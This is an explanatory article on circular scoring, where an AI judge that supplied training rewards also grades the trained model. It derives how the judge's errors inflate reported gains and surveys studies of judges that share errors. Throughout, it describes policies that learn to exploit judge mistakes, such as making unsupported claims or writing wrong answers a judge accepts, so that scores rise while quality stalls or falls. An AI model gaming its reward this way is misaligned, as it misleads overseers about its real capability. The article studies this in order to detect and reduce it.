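# Scoring a language model with the AI judge it was trained against

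## Training with an AI judge and grading with an AI judge

Developers first pre-train a language model to continue text, then adjust how it answers people's requests in post-training. Post-training needs a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. A short script supplies that signal when a question has a known answer, as in much of mathematics, or when a program must pass a set of tests. Medical advice, summaries and essays have no known answer or set of tests to check against, so for these tasks developers now commonly get the signal from another language model.

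The language model being trained is the policy, and the model that scores or compares its outputs is the judge. After training, developers also use a judge to measure how much the policy has improved, and they may pick the same judge that supplied the training signal or a closely related one. Training tends to reinforce answers that the judge mistakenly favors, so the judge's scores can rise faster than the quality of the answers, or rise while quality falls.

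### What a judge does

Some judges are reward models, which developers fit to past preferences so that they output a score for any answer. Others are ordinary chat models prompted with grading instructions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) uses one term for both, and the difference matters little here because both make mistakes.

A judge's simplest output is a score for one answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks the judge to write out its reasoning and then rate the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A judge can also compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Either way, developers sometimes also give the judge a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable.

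A rubric breaks the grading into parts. It is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the total weight of the criteria marked met, divided by the total weight of all of them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, working from a reference answer, and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. In the version that added up the marks, the labels stood for weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. (A Pitfall criterion names an error, and an answer earns the weight by avoiding it.)

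Rubrics are attractive because anyone can read what earned the points. They also seem to make judges better. Gunjal and colleagues found that judges of every size picked the preferred answer more often with a rubric than without one. But a model still does the marking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven candidate judges on medical rubrics against the majority vote of three stronger models. The candidates wrongly credited between 4.4% and 37.1% of the criteria they marked.

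### From a verdict to a training signal

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method for human preferences, but an AI judge can supply the pairs equally well.

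*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the judge gives each answer a reward, and the update makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly the update affects it, is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the judge overrates every answer by the same amount, the advantages stay the same. Its errors affect training only when they differ between answers in the group.

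Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses preferences or scores supplied by a model rather than a person. In self-rewarding training, the policy or a copy of it is also the judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them under a grading prompt, and the researchers then trained it with DPO on pairs drawn from those scores. They ran this cycle three times in all. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists self-rewarding among the main uses of judges in training, but cautions that accurate rewards are harder to guarantee when one model fills both roles.

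### The judge as examiner

Benchmarks for open-ended tasks also use judges, and they report one of two numbers. One is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's, usually that of a fixed baseline model. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, reports a win rate, and its second version uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the default judge. A win rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were.

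The other number is a mean score. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, averages rubric scores over its prompts. Physicians wrote the rubrics, but a model grades the responses. The judge that supplied the training reward can therefore also be the grader on a benchmark built with human expertise.

Cost explains much of the spread of AI judges in both training and grading. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical prompts for five passes, with sixteen answers to each prompt on every pass, or about a million answers to grade in a single run. They checked their judges against medical experts' labels for 100 prompts. Price also affects the choice of judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained against a cheap judge, gpt-4o-mini, and kept claude-sonnet-4-6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, for periodic checks. A lab that can afford only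 the cheap judge for training may well use it for the final score too.

Another, older reason made training on the test measure seem like good practice. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how researchers in translation and summarisation worried that they trained systems to predict the next word but evaluated them with quite different measures. Reinforcement learning let them train on the evaluation measure directly. The measures of the time mostly counted words shared with a human-written reference, and the systems learned to produce disfluent text that scored well. Measures that compare meaning reduced the problem, and using validated metrics as rewards became normal.

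Reward models for chat assistants then developed largely separately from that work, although, as Gehrmann points out, a reward model and an evaluation metric do the same task, estimating how good a piece of generated text is. In Gehrmann's citation counts, fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods but argues that neither tool can replace the other, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

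### Circular scoring

The training judge is the AI judge whose scores or preferences developers use to train the language model, and the evaluation judge is the one whose scores they report as the result. Scoring is circular when developers offer scores from the training judge, or from a judge that shares its errors, as evidence of improvement.

A developer uses the training judge's score as evidence when they report it in a results table to show that the policy has become better at medicine or writing. A developer who only watches the score to see whether a run is working has not yet made a claim about quality.

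Using a different model as the evaluation judge does not by itself rule out circularity, because the two judges may make the same errors. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B only to grade the finished policies. This separates the two roles, but GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B come from the same developer. If they tend to accept the same bad answers, a policy that has learned to score well with the smaller one will also score well with the larger, so the overlap in their errors needs to be measured. Circularity is therefore a matter of degree, ranging from one judge in both roles to two judges that share only the task.

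Researchers also use "circular" for a model that scores text it wrote itself. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on grading machine-written reports, calls these scores "circular judgments". This may also inflate a score, but it is a different problem from circular scoring, in which the judge helped train the model that wrote the text. Gunjal and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini both to reward a Qwen policy and to grade it afterwards, so their scoring was circular even though gpt-4o-mini wrote none of the answers. If a self-rewarding model also graded its own final evaluation, the scoring would be circular in both senses.

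A circular score may accurately reflect how much the policy improved, but the score would be the same if the policy had only learned what the judge accepts.

### One answer through the loop

The following case is invented, but the question comes from the grading instructions Mahmoud and colleagues gave their judges, and the mistake is one they found repeatedly.

A user asks how to reduce electricity use at home. The rubric has four criteria, with weights that add up to 10:

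- The answer names at least three practical measures (weight 3).
- It recommends turning down the electric heating and explains why that saves more than changing light bulbs (weight 4).
- It tells the user how to find out which appliances draw the most power (weight 2).
- It uses plain language (weight 1).

One of the policy's answers reads: "Switch to LED bulbs, unplug idle devices and turn down the heating. Turning down the heating matters most." It names three measures in plain language, which is worth 4 points. It leaves out the appliances, and it recommends turning down the heating without giving a reason, so it does not meet the heating criterion either. The judge marks the heating criterion as met anyway, so the answer scores 0.8 instead of the correct 0.4.

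A common mistake by AI judges is to credit a criterion when the answer satisfies only part of it. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to credit a criterion only if the answer satisfied every part. They collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge had credited a criterion that all three models on their panel rejected. In 16.6% of those cases, the answer made the main claim but left out the required reason, contrast or qualification.

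Suppose the policy has written sixteen answers to this prompt. Twelve only list measures, three also claim that heating matters most without giving a reason, and one makes the claim and gives a proper reason. GRPO uses the scores to raise or lower the probability of each answer as follows.

| Kind of answer | Number | Judge's score | Correct score | Push from judge's scores | Push from correct scores |
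|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists measures only | 12 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.58 | −0.26 |
| Adds the bare claim | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +1.73 | −0.26 |
| Adds the claim and the reason | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +1.73 | +3.87 |

The judge's marks reinforce the bare claim and the explained one equally, whereas correct marks would have reinforced the bare claim slightly and the explained one strongly. Since three answers contain the bare claim and only one contains the reason, most of the reinforcement goes to the bare claim.

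After a few hundred such updates, the policy ends every answer by saying that one measure is the most important. The developers test it on questions from outside the training set, with new rubrics in the same format. Asked about water bills, the policy lists three measures and says that fixing leaks matters most. The rubric requires a reason, but the answer gives none, and the same judge credits it again.

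If the untrained policy's answers to the test questions fall into the proportions in the table, training raises the judge's mean score from 0.5 to 0.8, a reported gain of 0.3. With correct marking, the mean score falls from 0.425 to 0.4, because one answer in sixteen gave a reason before training and none do afterward. Inflation, the reported gain minus the true gain, is 0.325, which is larger than the reported gain because the answers became slightly worse.

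### New prompts and new judges

The developers in this example followed standard machine-learning practice by keeping their test questions out of training, which guards against a policy that has only memorised its training examples. Held-out prompts also show whether a behaviour carries over to new requests. Here the policy's habit carried over perfectly, and so did the judge's mistake, because the judge misgrades a type of answer that the policy can give to any question.

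A held-out judge is one that supplied none of the training signal. Grading with it tests whether the score reflects anything beyond the training judge's marking, but only to the extent that the two judges make different errors. Using a held-out judge and choosing one with different errors are separate precautions, and a study can easily take one without the other.

The main check in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) is the reward on held-out rubric examples, which rose along with the training reward. The paper reasonably concludes that the improvement was not confined to the sampled training prompts. It acknowledges that the project had not yet measured the judge's agreement with people or with other judges, and it leaves the judge's reliability an open question.

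Yang and colleagues trained policies on medical and science rubrics and tested them on separate benchmarks. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a reference judge graded the same answers. A reference judge is a held-out judge, usually stronger, that serves as the best available check. Both scores rose early in training. Later, the training judge's score kept rising on the unfamiliar prompts while the reference judge's score fell. Testing on new prompts with only the training judge would have missed this decline.

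The reference judge is also a language model. A fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's curve up or down but would not make the two curves diverge. However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence alone cannot rule out that the reference judge's errors change as the policy changes.

A reader who sees a published gain of this kind therefore needs to know how large the inflation is likely to be, in points of score or win rate, and whether it ever accounts for the whole gain. The reader also needs to know how common circular scoring is among published results, which depends on which judge graded them, and how much of the inflation goes away when a second model, a human rater or a checkable answer is used instead.

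## Why a training judge overstates the gain it produced

In the electricity example, the judge overrated a bare claim, so training reinforced it as strongly as a properly explained one. A short derivation shows how much of a reported gain comes from better answers, how much comes from the judge's errors, and which errors matter.

### Quality plus error

The judge's score for an answer is J = Q + e, where Q is the quality the score should measure and e is the judge's error, which is positive when the judge overrates the answer. Suppose that, for a given prompt, training multiplies the probability of each answer the policy might write by exp(bJ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which statisticians call exponential tilting. The number b measures the strength of training. At b = 0 the policy is unchanged, and as b grows, probability moves towards answers with higher scores.

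Tilting is a fair simplified model of what developers do. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the tilted policy is the exact optimum of that objective, and that a weaker penalty means a larger b. Real training only approximates the tilted policy, because the rescaling step requires a sum over every possible answer.

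Now let X be anything that varies from answer to answer, such as length, quality or score. Its mean under the tilted policy is

mean of X = E[X exp(bJ)] / E[exp(bJ)],

where E is the average over the starting policy's answers. Differentiating this ratio with respect to b gives the tilted mean of X times J, minus the tilted mean of X times the tilted mean of J. That difference is the covariance of X and J under the tilted policy, so

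rate of change of the mean of X = Cov(X, J).

Covariance is positive when answers with above-average J also tend to have above-average X. The variance of J is its covariance with itself. Substituting J, Q and e for X gives three rates:

- The reported gain grows at the rate Var(J).
- The true gain grows at the rate Cov(Q, J).
- Inflation grows at the rate Cov(e, J).

The first rate is the sum of the other two because J = Q + e. The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses the same identity to give conditions under which a proxy score rises while true value stalls or falls.

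Across the sixteen answers in the household-electricity example, Var(J) is 0.03, Cov(Q, J) is 0.0075 and Cov(e, J) is 0.0225, so only a quarter of the reported gain is real at first. A complete tilt would leave only answers that make the heating claim, still in the starting ratio of three bare claims to one explained claim, and mean quality would rise from 0.425 to 0.5. The policy in the example did worse because it settled on the more common bare claim and stopped giving reasons. Real training can therefore inflate a score more than the tilt predicts.

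### Which errors inflate

A constant bias has zero covariance with J, so it drops out here just as it does from GRPO's advantages.

A judge's bias doesn't inflate the measured gain if it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, because training moves probability among answers to the same prompt. For example, the judge could overrate all answers to easy questions by the same amount, and underrate all answers to hard ones by the same amount, without overstating the gain. For the same reason, agreement between a judge and people across many prompts can be a poor guide to how well the judge will work in training. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with stored reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 within prompts, because much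 of the overall agreement was about which prompts drew good answers. Picking the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect picking would have achieved. Landesberg studied selection among finished answers, some of them from different models, and did not train a policy. But training also depends on differences between answers to one prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one.

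Random noise that the judge redraws at each grading does not carry over either. If every answer has the same chance of a lucky grade, over many gradings luck multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, and the rescaling removes it. Noise can make training slower or less effective, but a fresh grading of the trained policy's answers will contain no more luck than a fresh grading of the old policy's answers.

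That leaves systematic error that differs between answers to the same prompt. The judge's tendency to credit bare claims in the electricity example is one such error, which is why Cov(e, J) was positive there. Overrating one exact sentence would do little harm, because a trained policy writes new answers and needs a pattern it can learn.

### The same gain under a second judge

Suppose a second judge, with score K = Q + f, grades the policy that trained on J. The mean of K changes at the rate Cov(K, J) = Cov(Q, J) + Cov(f, J). The first term is the rate of true gain, which is the same as before because the policy hasn't changed. The second term is the inflation rate, which equals Cov(f, e) + Cov(f, Q).

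The term Cov(f, e) measures the error the two judges share. It is large when the second judge overrates the same answers as the first, even if the judges have different names and developers.

The term Cov(f, Q) comes from the second judge's scale. A judge that exaggerates differences in quality will overstate the gain even if it shares none of the first judge's mistakes, and a judge that gives scores that are too close together will understate it. So a smaller gain under a held-out judge doesn't prove inflation, because the two judges may spread their scores differently. Scale differences are a harder explanation to support when the held-out judge's score falls while the training judge's rises, because a change of scale cannot reverse the direction.

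### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Best-of-n selection puts the same kind of pressure on a judge without any training. The policy writes n answers and the system outputs the one the judge scores highest. Suppose that, across the answers to a prompt, quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.5, and that the judge makes the same error if it grades an answer again.

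The score then has variance 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.225. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer scores on average 1.766 × 1.225, or about 2.16, above an average answer. Quality accounts for 1 of the 1.5 units of variance, so on average it accounts for two-thirds of that excess. The true gain is about 1.44 and the inflation is about 0.72.

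Suppose two other judges grade the chosen answers, both with errors of variance 0.5. One judge's errors are independent of the first judge's, and the other's correlate with them at 0.6, which gives a covariance of 0.3.

| Judge grading the chosen answers | Covariance with J | Reported gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge that chose them | 1.5 | 2.16 | 0.72 |
| A judge with independent errors | 1.0 | 1.44 | 0 |
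| A judge whose errors correlate at 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.87 | 0.43 |

Each reported gain is the covariance divided by 1.5 and multiplied by 2.16. When the two judges' errors have equal variance, the share of the inflation that remains after switching judges equals the correlation between their errors. If that correlation is 0.6, switching removes only 40% of the inflation.

The judge with independent errors gives the right gain on average, even though it is no more accurate than the training judge. This would hold even if its errors had four times the variance, although the developers would need more prompts to average out the noise. A mediocre judge with different errors can therefore measure a gain better than a good judge that shares the training judge's errors.

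If the first judge's error were instead entirely noise, drawn afresh at each grading, the chosen answers would still show an excess of 2.16 in the scores used to select them, but an excess of 1.44 if the same judge graded them again.

Khalaf and colleagues compare this excess to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Scientists call the problem circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for people who write and review scientific papers, describes it as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In its example, researchers measure how neurons fire before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then group the neurons by their starting activity, and those that began low appear to rise. But some of the starting readings were low by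 chance, and a second reading would have been higher without any manipulation.

The usual remedy is to select with one set of measurements and estimate with another. In the neuron example, new readings are enough because the error is random. For an AI judge, the second set also has to come from a source with different errors, as the question about water bills showed.

### Pass-or-fail judging

Many judges only accept or reject. Let accuracy be the share of answers that are correct, the true-positive rate the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so

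pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

The pass rate can rise while accuracy stands still if the policy's wrong answers become more acceptable to the judge.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this overstatement on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained with DPO to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou required a short answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to an average of 0.938 over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

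The identity accounts for the rise in pass rate. Before training, the model accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, which gives a pass rate of 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. In the run with the smallest effect, it accepted 90.6% of wrong answers after training, while its acceptance rate for correct ones barely changed. With the average accuracy, these rates give a pass rate of 0.92, and nearly all of the increase comes from accepting more wrong answers.

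Zhou's headline figure is the gap of 0.735 between pass rate and accuracy after training. Most of that gap was there before training, when the judge's pass rate already exceeded accuracy by 0.507. The inflation is the roughly 0.23 that training added. Someone comparing the model's pass rates before and after training would see only the rise of 0.22, none of which came from better accuracy on this test.

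To check what caused the rise, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for exactly matching the known answer. On the smaller test used for this comparison, training on the model's own verdicts raised its pass rate by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat. With the exact-match reward, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. Both versions used the same training method and data, so the judge's verdicts caused the rise.

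When a judge grades answers pass or fail, the pass rate cannot exceed 1, so it can overstate accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its starting accuracy was 0.836, which left room for a gap of 0.164. The observed gap was 0.086. Models that are often wrong leave the most room for inflation, and they are also the ones developers most want to improve.

The covariances again take a simple form. The reported gain initially grows at the rate pass rate × (1 − pass rate), and the true gain at accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate). With Zhou's starting figures, these rates are 0.203 and 0.052, so the tilt would predict that about a quarter of the early reported gain was real. But accuracy did not improve. This may be because the figures pool all the questions. If the judge accepts correct answers more often mainly because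 some questions are easy, it gives little help in choosing between answers to the same question.

Zhou also tried best-of-16 selection on programming problems, using hidden unit tests to measure true success. The model, this time Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote sixteen programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 0.20 for a program taken at random and by 0.588 for the program the judge picked from the sixteen. Selection raised the true success rate from 0.27 to 0.29, so only 0.02 of the reported gain of about 0.41 was real.

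### Where quality peaks and then falls

In the best-of-16 example, harder selection always improves true quality. With normal distributions, the covariances stay the same as the optimization strength b grows, so the true gain remains two-thirds of the reported gain. This normal model can represent a judge that overstates a gain, but not quality that rises for a while and then falls.

For quality to fall, Cov(Q, J) has to become negative, meaning that among the answers the policy now writes, the higher-scoring ones tend to be worse. This can happen because the tilt changes which answers are common, and a judge whose score tracks quality well on the starting policy's answers may track it badly on answers that policy would almost never have written. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from a traffic simulation, where the policy that exploited its reward left cars standing indefinitely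 on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. For a language model, answer length is a more likely example. Longer answers may be better within the range of lengths the judge learned from, but the judge may keep rewarding length well beyond that range.

The training judge's own score gives no warning, since it grows at the rate Var(J) and a variance is never negative.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where true quality peaks as answers are optimised against a training judge. Later work has followed their experiment closely. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they wanted, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. It compared 100,000 pairs of a policy's answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy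 reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised answers against a proxy, by either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked both models' scores. The proxy served as the training judge, and the gold model's score was the true quality by definition.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted two curves:

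- best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β). For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 when choosing among 16 answers and about 10 when choosing among 60,000. The researchers picked the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near that point.

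Larger proxies gave smaller values of β and higher peak gold scores. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as the smaller policy's.

Gao and colleagues connect α to the same arithmetic as the best-of-16 example. If the proxy equals quality plus independent normal noise, quality makes up, on average, a fixed fraction of any excess score, Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(e)). They point out that this alone would make the gold score rise for as long as the proxy score does, so the gold score's peak must have another cause. They think the main cause is that the policy moves away from the kinds of answers the proxy learned from, and they attribute most of β to this.

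Gao and colleagues calculate that, in reinforcement learning, refitting the proxy k times on fresh answers over the same total distance would add β d log k to the gold score. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up across rounds, neither of which they tested. On that calculation, a developer who refits the proxy would reduce the bend but would not reduce the steady loss to noise.

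The gold model was also a language model, so the experiment couldn't measure any difference between its preferences and what people want. The proxies also learned directly from the gold model's labels, whereas a prompted judge does not learn from the people it stands in for. The paper is good evidence that the pattern exists, but its coefficients do not apply to a current judge and policy.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. As the number of comparisons M increased from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy closely followed the square root of log M. That quantity rises by only about 40% over this 500-fold range, so collecting more comparisons raises the peak score slowly. Log M without the square root fitted nearly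 as well for the smallest proxies. The study selected among finished answers and did not train a policy.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that for best-of-n and several related methods, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. They also showed that a judge's errors on a small share of answers can be enough to cause a reversal. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and set the proxy score equal to quality except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. Quality rose and then fell as n grew. When the error affected only the top 5% of answers, a softer selection rule that sometimes passed over the highest scorer gave 10% more quality than plain best-of-n from about n = 50. The highest-scoring of 50 answers is in that top 5% about 92% of the time, so a judge that is right on 95% of the starting policy's answers can be wrong on nearly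 all the answers it selects.

With only one turning point, a developer can look for the setting at which Cov(Q, J) reaches zero and stop there. To find that setting, the developer needs true-quality scores for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model used as a judge, or from a stronger reward model that takes too much compute to use throughout. This second judge has its own error, f. If f covaries positively with J, the second judge's score will still be rising when quality has begun to fall, and the developer will stop too late.

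## When two judges share errors

A second judge fails as a check to the extent that it overrates the same answers as the training judge. This can happen in at least seven ways, and several may apply to one pair of judges. Some arise from the models' weights, and others from the texts, rubrics and labels that developers give them.

Most of the evidence comes from grading tasks with trusted answers. Researchers note which items each judge gets wrong and correlate the two records. The correlation is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. These studies mostly used answers that didn't come from a policy trained against a judge, so they show how much judges' errors overlap before a policy is trained against one of them.

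### One model, or two from the same family

Two judges share errors most directly when the second reuses the training judge's weights with a new prompt. Rewording can fix a fault in the instructions, such as a criterion that the judge misreads, but it doesn't change the knowledge or preferences in the model's weights. Removing this source of shared error requires a judge with different weights. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations within juries made up of a single model at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Rewording also does little to reduce the errors that different models share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models the same questions. The average correlation between their errors stayed at 0.39 to 0.40 when he reworded the question or reversed the order of the labels, and it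 rose to 0.46 when he asked the models to reason first.

A larger or smaller model of the same family has different weights but usually shares much of its training data and its developer's methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against the 13% expected by chance. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to that agreement and a shared architecture added 7.6. On a second leaderboard of 71 models, a shared developer added only 2.2 points.

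Training a model to be a judge doesn't necessarily remove biases from its pre-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama leaned towards words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards words about communion, or ties to other people. More preference data narrowed the difference, but one set of reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences. To avoid errors that come from a shared base model, a developer needs a judge built on a different one, and a different product name doesn't guarantee that.

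### Judges that learned from other judges

A developer who finds a strong judge too expensive may train a cheaper one on its labels or written reasoning. The cheaper judge then learns the strong judge's mistakes along with its correct verdicts, because the labels don't show which verdicts are wrong. The proxies in the experiment by Gao and colleagues learned from their gold model in this way. If the strong judge later grades the policy, its grade can reveal only the errors that the cheaper judge added. Training the cheaper judge on labels from people, or from a model that plays no part in the evaluation, would remove this source of shared errors.

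### Text that the evaluation judge wrote

The policy can also learn directly from the evaluation judge by training on text the judge wrote. Concern about this grew out of research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. Several groups had reported this tendency by 2024, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025).

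Later measurements varied much more. On Arena-Hard, *UDA* (2025) compared each judge's ratings of its own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers, and found self-preference from −38% to +90%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

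Quality confounds these comparisons, because a strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges rate selections instead of generated prose, so that writing style could not affect the score. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had made a selection. They scored selections higher when told the selections were their own and lower when told they were another's, whoever had made them. So some of the self-preference in the earlier comparisons may have come from style, which a policy can pick up from training text.

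Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested in *Preference Leakage* whether AI judges favor models trained on their own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B, the "student", on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against one another. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's on 55.1% of the questions, but Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student on 36.8%. Both judges compared the same answers, so the 18.3-point difference cannot come from the answers' quality. The study's leakage score is close to this difference when the students are evenly matched.

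With GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, Li and colleagues then varied the link between the evaluation judge and the model that wrote the training text:

| Writer of the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series of the same family | 2.8% |

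The score falls as the link weakens. However, the judges in the bottom row were also older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and may have differed from the others in other ways too. The effect also depends on the teachers. When the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama, the score was about zero.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' text, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for one pair of teachers fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect, so a judge can reward its own writing style without identifying the author.

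Leakage was much smaller, 5.2%, when the teacher wrote no text and only supplied preferences for DPO. This setup is closer to ordinary RLAIF, although one round of DPO applies less optimization pressure than a long reinforcement learning run. Leakage inflates a reported gain only if the judge's text enters training between the baseline and final measurements. If the starting policy had already learned the judge's style, its baseline score is too high as well, and leakage instead distorts comparisons with other developers' models. Using a judge that wrote none of the training text prevents leakage through that text.

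Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models that merely resemble them. They gave 8,707 questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once for a written answer. Nine judges marked the written answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models whose multiple-choice mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The study did not establish that similarity caused the higher marks.

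### Shared rubrics, reference answers and preference data

Two judges with nothing else in common will share errors if both work from the same flawed rubric. Suppose a medical rubric has no criterion for correct dosage. Both judges may apply every criterion correctly and still give full marks to an answer with a dangerous dosage. Using a different or more accurate judge doesn't help here. The developer needs a new rubric, preferably by another author working from other sources.

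Errors in reference answers affect scores in the same way. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each developer and scored the other models by their agreement with its answers. Models less accurate than the reference model scored above their true accuracy, especially those related to it, because they often gave the same wrong answers. More accurate models scored below their true accuracy, because they lost credit for being right when the reference model was wrong.

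A shared rubric can also arise by accident. *DoGMaTiQ* grades a report against a list of facts it should contain. The paper warns that the system under test may end up with the same list, or a similar one, because the same model or a similar prompt produced both. To prevent this, it drew the facts from source documents and used a different model family, which worked against the one attack it tested.

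Reward models may also share errors because they learned from the same human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the Skywork dataset and compared the skews in its human choices with the models' biases. It suggests that reward models often rely on such skews more heavily than the people did. Models that share such a bias would agree with one another, but their agreement would be weak evidence of quality. Removing this source of shared error would take different preference data, not just a different base model.

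### Habits common to most judges

Two judges can share errors without being related, because many judges favour longer answers, a confident tone, or whichever answer comes first. *When the Judge Changes* found that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model and still changed 12% to 15% of verdicts from the stronger MiniMax models. A measure of bias towards answers padded with harmless text was 0.547 for the Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

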